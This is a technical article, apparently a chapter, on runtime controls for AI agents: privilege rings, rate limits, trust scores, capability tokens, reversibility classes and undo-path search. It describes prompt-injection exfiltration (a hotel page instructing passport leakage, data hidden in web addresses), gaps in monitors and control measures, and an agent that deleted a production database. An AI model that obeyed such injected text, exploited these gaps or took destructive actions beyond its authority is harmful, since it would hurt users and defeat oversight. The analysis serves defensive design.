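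The limit on a child's ring depends on the parent's effective ring, which includes any elevation. A parent elevated to Ring 1 for five minutes could therefore delegate to a child in Ring 1, and the specification doesn't require the child to leave Ring 1 when the parent does. A careful implementation would give the child's Ring 1 access the same expiry time as the parent's.

### 15,100 calls in five minutes

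The runtime enforces each ring's call limit with a token bucket, in which every call costs one token. In Ring 1, the bucket holds 100 tokens and gains 50 a second. If it starts full, a five-minute elevation permits

100 + (50 × 300) = 15,100 calls.

The same five minutes would permit 6,040 calls in Ring 2, and a one-hour elevation to Ring 1 would permit 180,100. Any of the Ring 1 calls may be irreversible, so the trip agent could send about 15,000 emails within the limit with only one attestation.

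Few agents would reach that number. Ring 1 allows 16 tools to run at once, so if each email took a second to send, the agent could send at most 4,800 in five minutes. A model that wrote each call separately, at two seconds a call, would send 150. But the agent could write a program that sent emails faster by making calls in a loop, and even 150 wrong emails would do harm. The tutorial's limit of 1,000 calls a minute for Ring 1 would still allow about 5,000 in five minutes.

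Rate limits that rise with privilege make sense for managing throughput. A web service, for example, may give trusted customers more capacity because they have legitimate work to do and are unlikely to overload it deliberately. But to contain an agent, the limits should be lower for more harmful calls, so that it can make fewer of them before someone checks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one request, so no limit on calls per second would have helped.

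Operators can change the defaults. A Ring 1 bucket that held one token and gained one a minute would permit six calls during a five-minute elevation. But the limit applies to all of the agent's calls, so it would slow flight searches as much as emails. A separate allowance for irreversible calls would work better. A parent agent and its children should share that allowance, because each agent now has its own bucket, and ten agents in Ring 1 can make ten times as many calls as one.

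### Why a good record is not enough

A trust score summarizes an agent's past behavior, but the runtime must decide whether to allow its next call. An agent that often breaks rules deserves less freedom, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes. An agent that makes such a mistake in 3% of its tasks still has about a 5% chance of finishing 100 tasks without one.

The record may also come from a different kind of work. None of the five categories separates reversible from irreversible actions, so an agent could earn its score through months of flight searches and then use it to delete a database. The identity record also has no field for the underlying model or its instructions, so a developer could replace the model and keep the old one's score. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a proposal for checking agents that spend money, similarly points out that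 possession of a cryptographic key shows control of the key but not which program is running.

An attacker can also take over a trusted agent without changing its score. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A hotel's confirmation page might contain an instruction for the trip agent to email the traveler's passport details to someone else. Agents with scores of 0.40 and 0.97 could both read that page, but only the second has the privilege to send the email, so a high score makes an agent a more useful target.

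Microsoft includes a detector for sudden changes in behavior. It compares an agent's mix of actions in the last hour with its mix over the last 30 days, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is an action's share of the recent activity, q is its usual share, and the sum runs over every kind of action. The detector raises an alert if D exceeds 0.5. Suppose an agent's actions are normally 90% searches and 10% emails. If half of the last hour's actions were emails, D would be 0.51 with natural logarithms, just enough for an alert. But if an injection changed only the recipients of the agent's usual emails, the mix of actions would be the same and D would be zero. The detector also needs at least five recent actions before it can raise an alert, and the first of them may already have done the harm.

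### Refunds without email

Rings also can't separate the permissions of two agents when each needs one that the other shouldn't have, and better scores couldn't fix this. Suppose a shop has a billing agent that should issue refunds but not send emails, and a support agent that should send emails but not issue refunds. Each ring includes all the permissions of the rings below it. If refunds and emails require the same ring, both agents can do both. If refunds require a more powerful ring, the billing agent can also send emails, and if emails require the more powerful ring, the support agent can also issue refunds. Adding more rings wouldn't help, because the permissions would still be in a single order.

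The toolkit can handle this case with a second control. In Microsoft's tutorial, a "capability guard" lists the tools that an agent may or may not use, so an operator could put the billing agent in Ring 1 and block its email tool. The tutorial's sample for Ring 1 blocks a tool for deleting databases but permits everything else, including any dangerous tool that a developer adds later. A list of permitted tools would be safer.

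Even a correct list of permitted tools doesn't determine whose orders the billing agent may refund. Suppose a customer asks the agent to refund order 5512, which belongs to someone else, to the customer's own card. The runtime allows the call because the agent may use the refund tool, so the customer can use the agent's authority to get a refund they had no right to.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that the program confuses its own authority to act with the caller's choice of what it should act on. An agent can be a confused deputy even when it follows a polite request exactly. The ring check can't catch the error because it compares the agent's ring with the action's required ring and doesn't check the rights of the person who asked.

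### Permissions for one task

In the capability approach, authority takes the form of a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a particular resource and grants specific rights to it. The customer's request would come with a capability for that customer's own orders. The agent would have to use that capability to issue the refund, and the capability would not work for order 5512. An agent can pass a weaker capability to another agent but can't make a stronger one.

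Tallam applies this to chains of delegation. The last agent in a chain has only the permissions that every member of the chain holds:

effective permissions = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Each C is the set of unexpired permissions held by one member. For example, a manager may be allowed to issue refunds, send emails and delete records, a planning agent to issue refunds and send emails, and a third agent only to issue refunds. An attacker who takes over the third agent can then do nothing except issue refunds.

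Tallam's design also takes earlier actions into account. It can block an agent from sending data outside the company after the agent has read something confidential, even if it would normally allow the message. In tests of the part that makes these decisions, permissions narrowed correctly in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam did not test the full system with live agents, so the results support the logic of the design more than its value in practice.

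*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a more complete runtime. Its capabilities can include an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and other conditions. For the trip, a capability might permit one email to the client's address before six o'clock. A separate document sets the outer limits of the task, which even a broad capability can't exceed.

The runtime allows an action only if the agent's process is still active and holds a suitable capability, the action is within the task's limits, a fixed policy or a person approves, enough budget remains, and the call goes through an operation the runtime controls. A person's approval therefore can't make up for a missing capability, whereas an attestation in Microsoft's design gives the agent a whole ring of new permissions.

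Zhang's runtime also checks where information is going. It labels data by sensitivity and source, then compares the labels with what the recipient is allowed to receive. For some sensitive data, a person must approve the exact contents and recipient, and each approval works only once. If the traveler's passport number were labeled correctly, this check could stop the agent from sending it to a stranger, even if an injection had led the model to try.

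In Zhang's main evaluation, the runtime completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorized effects (0 of 119) and no wrongful refusals (0 of 119). A separate evaluation used real models in 42 runs. Twelve runs followed a standard set of workflows, and all were safe and successful. The other 30 compared two ways of showing tools to the model, and 13 of 15 runs were fully correct with each.

These are good results for a small test written by the system's own developer. Zhang presents them as describing the tested setup, not as general failure rates. The test didn't compare capabilities with privilege rings, so the results don't show how much more harm capabilities would prevent than a simpler system. Zhang also doesn't claim to stop prompt injection itself. An injected instruction can still misuse any permission the task needs, and a trusted recipient can still forward what it receives.

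Capabilities also take work to set up, because someone has to decide which permissions each task needs, often before the agent has chosen its steps. If they grant too few, the agent gets stuck or keeps asking for approval. If a tired developer grants every permission, the capabilities no longer limit the agent. Some companies have decided the effort is worthwhile. Microsoft, for example, rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent so that each task comes with its own authority, which expires when the task ends.

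### Rings as a default

Rings are still useful because they need little setup. A new agent starts with almost no power, and a tool gets a required ring as soon as someone describes it, so nobody has to write a rule for each combination of agent and tool. In the record of its decision to use rings, Microsoft adds that they make policies easier to explain and breaches easier to detect. Because there are only four levels, a developer can test every combination of an agent's ring and an action's required ring in a few minutes.

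Privilege rings work best if the ring sets an upper limit and finer rules decide what the agent may do within it. Each call should have to pass both checks. If a developer accidentally gives a new agent permission to use every tool, Ring 3 still stops it from changing anything through those tools. An agent that reaches Ring 1 still can't send an email unless its task includes permission to do so.

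For the trip, a person would read the message and approve that one email. The runtime would then raise the agent to Ring 1 for that call and give it a single-use capability limited to the approved text and the client's address. The agent could send one irreversible message instead of thousands. This depends on someone having already declared the email tool irreversible.

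## Labelling tools by whether their effects can be undone

The simplest reversibility check reads a label, such as "irreversible", that somebody gave the tool in advance. The runtime looks up the label before each call, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. This takes almost no time and doesn't need a second model to judge the action. But the check doesn't examine the action itself, so a wrong label gives the same wrong answer on every call. tianpan.co's *The Write Side of the Agent* (2026), a blog post for developers, recommends keeping such labels in each tool's configuration, where the runtime can act on them, rather than in documentation that only people read.

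### The toolkit's labels

Microsoft gives the developer four fields for describing how to undo an action:

| Field | What the developer enters | For the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Undo address | The function that reverses the action, or nothing | The hotel's cancellation function |
| Reversibility | Full, partial or none | Partial |
| Undo window | 0 to 86,400 seconds (24 hours), with 0 as the default | 86,400 |
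| Compensation method | The name of a strategy, or nothing | "Cancel and pay the fee" |

The undo window doesn't fit many real deadlines. Railway now delays volume deletions for 48 hours, but a developer could record only the first 24. A rental company may allow free cancellation until shortly before pick-up, which could be three weeks after the booking or two hours after it, so no fixed number is right for both. Setting the number too low only makes the runtime more cautious than necessary, but setting it too high could lead someone to rely on an undo that has expired. Microsoft doesn't explain whether the default of zero means there is no time to undo the action or no deadline for undoing it.

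Each default risk weight is the midpoint of a range. Fully reversible actions get 0.2 (from a range of 0.1 to 0.3), partly reversible ones 0.65 (0.5 to 0.8) and irreversible ones 0.95 (0.9 to 1). The weights rank the three labels, but they aren't estimates of the probability or severity of harm, and Microsoft doesn't say how it chose them.

As a shortcut, the runtime in Microsoft's sandboxing tutorial gets an action's label and weight from its name. It gives "file.read" a weight of 0.1, and it gives "deploy.k8s", which releases software to a Kubernetes system, a weight of 0.9 and labels it non-reversible. Yet the same tutorial includes a deployment step with an undo address. Either label could be right, because an operator can often undo a release by restoring the old version, but not fully if the new version has already deleted customers' records. The name doesn't distinguish these cases,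 so a developer who knows more has to override the weight and the ring by hand.

### Whether anyone tests the undo

Microsoft's specification doesn't require anyone to check that a declared undo works. The validation rules for an action cover the format of its identifier, the length of its name and execution address, and the range of its undo window. They don't require an action labeled fully reversible to have an undo address. The specification also lists the tests that every version of the software must pass, and none of them runs an undo.

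The toolkit's guide to sagas, Microsoft's *Saga Orchestration*, describes a further check that warns the developer if a step in a task's definition has no undo address. It doesn't warn the developer if the address is wrong. The runtime doesn't call the address until a later step has failed and the user already needs the undo. Of the 644 tests Microsoft lists for the whole package, four cover the component that pairs actions with their undo functions. These might show that the component stores an address correctly, but they can't show that a particular hotel's cancellation function does what the developer expects.

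Suppose the hotel moves its cancellation function to a new address. The tool is still labelled "partial", so an agent in Ring 2 can still book rooms, and nobody notices the problem until someone tries to cancel one. The developer could catch this by making a booking on the hotel's test system, calling the undo address, and comparing the booking record and account balance with their values before the booking. The test would need repeating whenever the hotel changed its software, but that is a modest amount of work for a tool that an agent may use thousands of times.

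### Hints from MCP servers

Many agents use tools that somebody else wrote, so the operator may not know enough to label them. A tool that comes through an MCP server can carry four hints about its behavior. Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's official blog, gives their meanings and the values that a client should assume if a hint is missing:

| Hint | Meaning | If missing |
|---|---|---|
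| Read-only | The tool doesn't change its environment | No |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, rather than only add to them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same values is safe | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

The defaults assume the worst. A client might run a read-only tool without asking the user but show a warning before a destructive one.

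None of the hints indicates whether anyone can undo the effect. A destructive action can be reversible. For example, deleting a file is destructive even if the folder keeps old versions and the user can restore the file in seconds. Sending an email destroys nothing, so a developer could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive. The flight hold, the hotel booking and the email to the client could all have the same four hints: not read-only, not destructive, not idempotent and open-world. A runtime that relied on the hints alone would have to stop all three or allow all three.

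The hints may also be false. A server can describe a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol's developer reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, therefore warns clients never to base decisions about using tools on hints from untrusted servers. When the standard's designers were discussing the hints, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. They agreed to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

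A client can act on an untrusted server's hint that a tool is destructive with little risk, because a false hint causes at worst an unnecessary warning. It needs to trust the server only when a hint would make it less careful. In practice, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat all servers the user has installed as equally trusted. Many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The blog advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox instead of relying on hints.

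### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose labels that deal with undo directly. They call them Reversibility Classes. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the business trip and similar tasks:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act | Searching for flights |
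| R1, Restorable | The agent can put the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify the user | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking the hotel with a $40 cancellation fee |
| R3, Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of effort | Ask every time | Changing who can open a company account |
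| R4, Irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act without authorization | Emailing the client |

The ring rule doesn't add up losses across calls, but a budget for R2 actions would. With a budget of $100 for fees, the agent could make two hotel bookings that each have a $40 cancellation fee, but it would have to ask before making a third.

Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

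1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion met the first condition, since Railway turned out to have the data, but failed the second because only Railway could restore it. Under these definitions the deletion would have been R3 at best, even though PocketOS apparently recovered everything.

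Under the third condition, the refundable flight hold fits R2 better than R1, because the airline has received the hold and taken the seat off sale while it lasts. The agent would therefore need approval or a budget to place the hold, even though canceling is free. Under Microsoft's labels, a developer could reasonably call the same hold fully reversible. The stricter classification is a nuisance for the user, but it takes account of the effect on other passengers, who may find the flight full because of the hold.

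Waghmare and Sufi make an exception that weakens this condition. They put a call in R4 if its purpose is to deliver something to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. If a call triggers a notification only as a by-product, they ignore the notification and classify the call by the change it makes. For example, an agent that moves a meeting may cause the calendar to email 20 people, and restoring the old time doesn't undo those emails. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary between the two cases needs clearer guidance.

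The classes also apply only when the tool does what the agent asked. They would not cover a bug that made the hotel's system book 100 rooms instead of one.

### Rules that look at the call's arguments

A single label for a whole tool is often too crude. A tool that runs database commands can count customer records or delete them all, depending on the arguments (the values the agent passes to it). In Waghmare and Sufi's system, each tool starts in the class that fits its broadest effect, and the developer can add rules that lower the class for particular kinds of call. The software checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or doesn't match any rule, the call stays in the original class.

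For example, a file editor may have a preview option that displays a change without saving it. A rule could put preview calls in R0 and keep ordinary edits in a higher class.

Database commands are harder to classify. Lowering the class of any command that doesn't contain the word "DELETE" would be unsafe because other commands can also remove data, the same weakness that a filter on shell commands has. Even a rule for commands that begin with "SELECT", the usual way to read from a database, would be unsafe, since such a command can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend rules that describe a narrow form of call known to be harmless, rather than rules that check for signs of danger.

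The software puts an unknown tool in R4 unless trusted MCP hints support a lower class. The operator can lower a class after recording a reason, except for a disclosure. The operator can also lower an action to R1 by having the system save a copy first. The software then requires confirmation of the copy before each call, and if the copy fails, the call returns to its original class.

This partly fills a gap in Microsoft's toolkit, which doesn't require anyone to show that an undo is available. But it confirms only that a copy exists, not that the copy is complete or that restoring it works. The operator also has to supply a separate backup system, because the software doesn't make the copy.

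Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their rules, and the software gave the expected class every time. They took the expected classes from the rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them. To test the labels against real effects, they first examined nine: two file previews, four file edits and three database queries. All nine matched their labels. Later experiments with files, Git and databases revealed exceptions, including an action labeled R1 whose documented undo didn't restore everything.

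### How far different labels agree

The same project includes a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. It places 333 tools in R0 and 115 (21.5%) in R4, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change something. Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited the registry with help from AI and still describe its labels as drafts.

They compared the registry with two other sets of labels. The first came from the tools' own MCP hints, which they converted to classes with a simple rule:

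- A read-only tool gets R0.
- An open-world tool that isn't read-only gets R4.
- A tool that isn't read-only or open-world gets R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't.

No combination of hints leads to R2. The comparison covered the 481 tools whose hints they could verify.

Sufi, one of the two people behind the proposal, produced the second set by reviewing 150 tools. He rated nine in conversation with an AI assistant, then approved in batches the assistant's ratings for another 139. He left the other two, both payment tools, unrated because there wasn't enough evidence about how they worked.

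| Registry class | Tools | Same class from MCP hints | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| Total | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

The hints and the registry disagreed on about a quarter of the tools (118 of 481). But most of the agreement came from tools that only read data, which are easy to label. Of the 178 tools that the registry lists as changing something, the hints gave the same class as the registry for only 83.

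Many of the disagreements have no practical effect, because both classes would require approval. For 61 tools, the choice of label would determine whether the runtime asked the user for approval. Of these, 41 would require approval only under the hints, and the other 20 only under the registry. Ten tools are read-only according to their hints but irreversible according to the registry, and these should be checked more closely before anyone relies on either label.

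The review disagreed with the registry about half the time, and its rating was higher in 67 of the 73 disagreements. The disagreement rate partly reflects Waghmare and Sufi's sample, which included every tool in R1 and R2, the two rarest classes. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise agreement to about 74%.

The result for R1 is more worrying than either total, because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. The reviewer kept just one of the 31 R1 tools there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Under these ratings, an agent would have to ask before using 30 of the 31 tools that the registry lists as safe to undo.

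Neither comparison measures how accurate the registry is. If the hints and the registry disagree about a tool, either could be wrong. Where a hint was missing, Waghmare and Sufi used the cautious default, so some of the disagreement may come from developers leaving hints blank. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy if both sources contained the same mistakes.

The review isn't an independent standard either, because the reviewer helped create the system and mostly approved an AI's suggestions. At least one suggestion was wrong, as the AI recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. Some differences also came from the definitions, such as whether to count a possible failure or an outside observer. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to run each tool under realistic conditions, try to undo its effects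 and check what remained.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested how the labels would work in a runtime, using 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench tests customer-service agents. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The software marked the recorded calls for which it would have asked for approval. It didn't rerun the agents, so the test doesn't show what they would have done after a refusal.

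The main version added a session guard, which takes the agent's earlier calls into account. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any later call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved every destination. The replay had no approved destinations. Waghmare and Sufi compared the guard with simpler rules, including one that requires confirmation before any call that writes something.

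The benchmark planted an attacker's instructions in 949 of the runs. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of the 47. The other 1,209 runs were benign (they contained no attack).

| Rule | Attack actions flagged, of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
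| Session guard, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Earlier version, with every web visit in R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard flagged all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the rule about writes, and made only nine more approval requests in the benign runs. But it flagged those 11 only because it treated reading the web as a possible disclosure.

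Reading a web page can leak data, because the agent has to send the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain other information. An attacker could tell the agent to read a private message, add its text to a web address and open the page. The attacker could then find the message in the server's records. A rule that checks only for writes would miss this, because the agent has only read a website.

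When Waghmare and Sufi treated web reading as harmless, the guard flagged 18 attack actions, the same number as the simpler rule, and made only four fewer approval requests. The five classes therefore added very little in this test. The improvement came from recognizing that a read can also send data out. An operator could get much the same benefit by adding one rule about web requests to a simple read/write check.

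The net increase of nine approval requests understates the increase where the guard helped. All 11 extra attack actions were in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where requests rose from 34 to 47 (38%) across the 21 benign runs. Requests fell by four in a simulated office workspace and didn't change anywhere else, including in the 1,112 customer-service runs. A company whose agents often combine private messages with web searches should expect an increase closer to the one in Slack. It could reduce the number of requests by approving the websites its agents normally use.

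Both rules would interrupt users often. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request under the session guard, and 118 under the rule about writes. Flagging an attack also may not stop it, because a person who answers several requests in every task may approve the harmful call.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

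The registry shows what agents could do with a collection of tools, but not how often they use each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates actual use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public programming interface and had its model, Claude, classify them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

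The registry's share of irreversible tools is about 27 times Anthropic's share of irreversible calls, partly because agents use some tools far more than others. A coding agent might read and edit files hundreds of times before it publishes anything, so a project with one irreversible tool out of five could still have very few irreversible calls. The registry also labels each tool by its broadest effect, while Anthropic classified individual calls. A tool that can run any database command therefore counts as dangerous in the registry even if agents mostly use it to look things up. The tools Anthropic's customers used also differed from those in the registry.

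Anthropic's figure also has weaknesses. Claude judged each call in context, including the conversation up to that point, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into full sessions, and there may have been safeguards Claude couldn't see. Some of the calls may have been simulations or safety tests. Nearly half were for software engineering, where many changes are easy to reverse, but even if every irreversible call came from other fields, the rate among those calls would be only about 1.6%. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expects agents to do more high-stakes work as they spread to other fields.

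At a rate of 0.8% per call, a session of 300 calls like those in the sample would include two or three irreversible ones on average, which a person could reasonably review. In the benign benchmark runs, the session guard prompted the user on 22% of all calls. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark tasks involved many changes to bookings and orders, and the guard also prompted the user about actions that someone could compensate for. Still, the gap suggests that labelling individual calls could save users many unnecessary prompts.

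People also seem to want fewer approval requests as they gain experience. Among people who had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Watching works well for file edits, which the user can reverse after noticing a mistake, but a sent email can't be undone, so the runtime needs to stop before sending one even when the user prefers to watch.

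## Searching for an undo path before an action runs

Before an action runs, the runtime can search for a sequence of further actions that would lead from the state the action would create back to the current one. This is a stronger check than a label, which only records someone's opinion that the action is reversible. If the search succeeds, the runtime also has the steps to follow if the user changes their mind.

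### The definition from automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Planning programs commonly describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can run, and effects, the facts that it deletes or adds. Running action a in state s gives a new state:

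a[s] = (s minus the facts that a deletes) plus the facts that a adds

An action a is reversible in state s if some sequence of actions π leads back to exactly s, so that π[a[s]] = s. For example, a refundable flight hold requires a free seat. It deletes the fact "seat free" and adds "seat held", and releasing the hold reverses both changes. Undoing an action can take more steps than the action itself. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an aircraft that has to refuel, fly back and refuel again to undo a single flight.

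Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state in which it runs. For example, deleting a storage volume can be undone if there is a backup elsewhere. Daum and colleagues therefore separate actions that are reversible in one particular state from actions that are reversible in every state the system can reach. They also use a stricter version, which requires an action to be reversible in every state the system's description allows, including impossible ones, such as a cup being both on a table and in a robot's hand. The strict version is easier to test because the program doesn't have to work out which states can occur, but it excludes some actions that are reversible in practice.

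Even an action that is reversible everywhere may need a different undo in different states. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, call an action uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it regardless of the starting state. In one of Daum and colleagues' test problems, switching off a satellite's instrument isn't uniformly reversible. Switching it back on loses its calibration, so the satellite has to turn toward a calibration target and then back to its earlier direction, and the turns depend on where it was pointing. A runtime that stores one undo function per tool, as Microsoft's toolkit does, can't represent such an undo unless the function checks the state.

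Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, applied these ideas to the operations that administrators use to control machines and disks in Amazon's cloud. Their program could check whether an operation can be undone, either in advance for all situations or just before use for the current one. An advance check needs to run only once, but it may reject an operation because of a situation that never arises. A check just before use covers only the situation the administrator is in, but the program has to read the current state first.

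Requiring exact reversal proved too strict for much of this work. For example, starting a virtual machine does not exactly reverse stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different network address. Weber and colleagues let the administrator list the properties that an undo must restore and ignore the rest, such as a resource's creation time. Daum and colleagues offer a looser test, which accepts any return to a state at least as good as the original for reaching the goal. One Amazon operation, which creates a group of machines that grows and shrinks with demand, passed this test after failing the exact one.

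### The cost of deciding

In the worst case, finding out whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning itself. Adding two actions turns any planning problem into a question about reversibility. The first leads from a special blank state to the problem's starting state. The second runs only when the goal has been reached and leads back to the blank state. The first action is reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution, so a program that could always decide reversibility quickly could also quickly decide whether a planning problem has a solution.

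The problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, but the time taken by all known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the description. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to actions with several possible outcomes, such as a booking request that may succeed or fail. The problem stays PSPACE-complete if a return only has to be possible, but it becomes EXPTIME-complete if the return has to be guaranteed whatever the outcome, which means that some cases provably take exponential time. An agent's user would want the guarantee because tool calls do fail.

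Most tools also take arguments, such as a city or a customer number. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a 2026 follow-up by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, covers actions with arguments. If the states of interest can be described by any logical formula, no program can decide in every case whether an action is reversible. With a fixed list of cities and customers, the problem becomes decidable but can require exponential memory. Requiring one fixed undo that works in every state brings the problem back to PSPACE, because the action's preconditions must then specify everything that the action or its undo touches. If the undo sequence also has a limited length, the problem is in the easier class NP.

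These results apply to the hardest possible cases. Real tools are often much simpler, since most change only a few facts. Weber and colleagues' program checked 35 Amazon operations in 11 seconds, which required solving 1,330 small planning problems. Daum and colleagues later checked the same 35 in about 16 seconds, using a method that considers all relevant states instead of a sample. Carrying out an undo can take much longer than finding it. A ten-step undo in Amazon's cloud took about 145 seconds.

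Writing the description is harder, because a planning program needs the preconditions and effects of every operation, and someone has to update them whenever a service changes.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have tried to avoid this work by estimating reversibility from experience. An earlier method described in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a program to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the change back. A robot that has often seen an intact vase before a broken one, but never the reverse, would learn that breakage is hard to undo. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that this method misses undos that take many steps, because it uses a fixed time window, and that it applies the same cut-off to every situation. The 2025 paper instead uses a running estimate tied to a rollback mechanism. Such methods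 suit simulators, where mistakes do little harm. An agent learning this way with real email would have to send messages before it could learn that sending them is irreversible.

### How POLAR scores a path

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, brought the search for an undo path to language-model agents. POLAR doesn't use a general planning program. A person, called the curator, writes a table that links each tool that changes something to the ways of undoing it. The table uses five relations:

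| Relation | Meaning | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the change | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The change is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the change at a known kind of loss, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
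| External side effect | The action sends something outside or hands the matter to a person | 0 |

The weight w (0 < w ≤ 1) represents the curator's confidence in the entry. The curator also sets a loss value (at least 0 and less than 1) in advance for each kind of loss.

Calls that only read data skip the check. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR proceeds as follows:

1. It rebuilds a record of the current state from the database and the calls that have already run. Nothing in this record depends on what the model believes.
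2. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks up ways to undo each one. It ignores entries that a language model drafted and no person has approved, and it checks any conditions against the current state.
3. It combines the undo steps into complete paths and scores every step.
4. It gives each path the score of its weakest step.
5. If no complete path scores at least 0.80, it refuses the calls and reports the step responsible.

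Suppose the trip agent wants to book a flight that the user can cancel for a fee. The curator has entered cancellation as a compensation with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 (both numbers are invented for this example). The cancellation step scores

0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855,

so the booking passes. If the agent proposes the booking and the email to the client together, the email scores 0 as an external side effect. The total is then min(0.855, 0) = 0, and POLAR refuses both. An average would have been 0.43, which would suggest that the pair was partly recoverable even though nobody can recall the email. But if the agent proposes one call at a time, the booking goes through before POLAR refuses the email, which leaves the user with half a trip, as the ring check did.

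Taking the minimum also ignores how losses accumulate. Ten bookings that each score 0.855 get the same overall score as one, although canceling all ten would cost ten times as much. POLAR does add up losses, but only to choose among paths that have already passed.

The score also combines the curator's confidence in an inverse with the loss from using it. An exact inverse that the curator is 85.5% confident about would score the same as the flight's cancellation, which is more certain but costs money. If the curator set the loss for the $200 hotel at 0.20 to match its $40 fee, the booking would score 0.76 and POLAR would refuse it. But the table assigns a loss to each kind of fee rather than each booking, so a $2,000 room with a $40 fee would get the same score if both fees were in one category.

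Although the formula can produce finely graded scores, the 979 paths that POLAR approved in one set of runs had only four different scores: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. A developer could get nearly the same decisions from four declared labels. But the search also produces a path that a person can inspect before the action runs, and it checks conditions against the current state, all without extra calls to a language model.

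### Why the undo could still fail

POLAR never runs the undo steps it finds, and the tested version didn't simulate the full state after the action. Kang and colleagues call a path a hypothesis about recovery. The path's value depends on the table, on what happens after the check and on the tools that carry out the undo.

An omission in the table can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the airline's booking tool also emails the itinerary to the client, but the curator entered only the cancellation. POLAR would find the cancellation path, score it at 0.855 and allow the booking. A full planning program would also miss the problem if its facts didn't include whether the client has read the email. It would accept an undo that deletes the agent's copy of the message, because that restores every fact in its description, even though the client would still be misinformed.

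An undo path can also stop working after the action runs. POLAR checks a condition such as "free cancellation still applies" when the agent is about to act, but the user may want to undo the action three days later, after the deadline. Someone else may take a traveler's old seat after the agent moves the traveler to a different one, so the agent can no longer move the traveler back.

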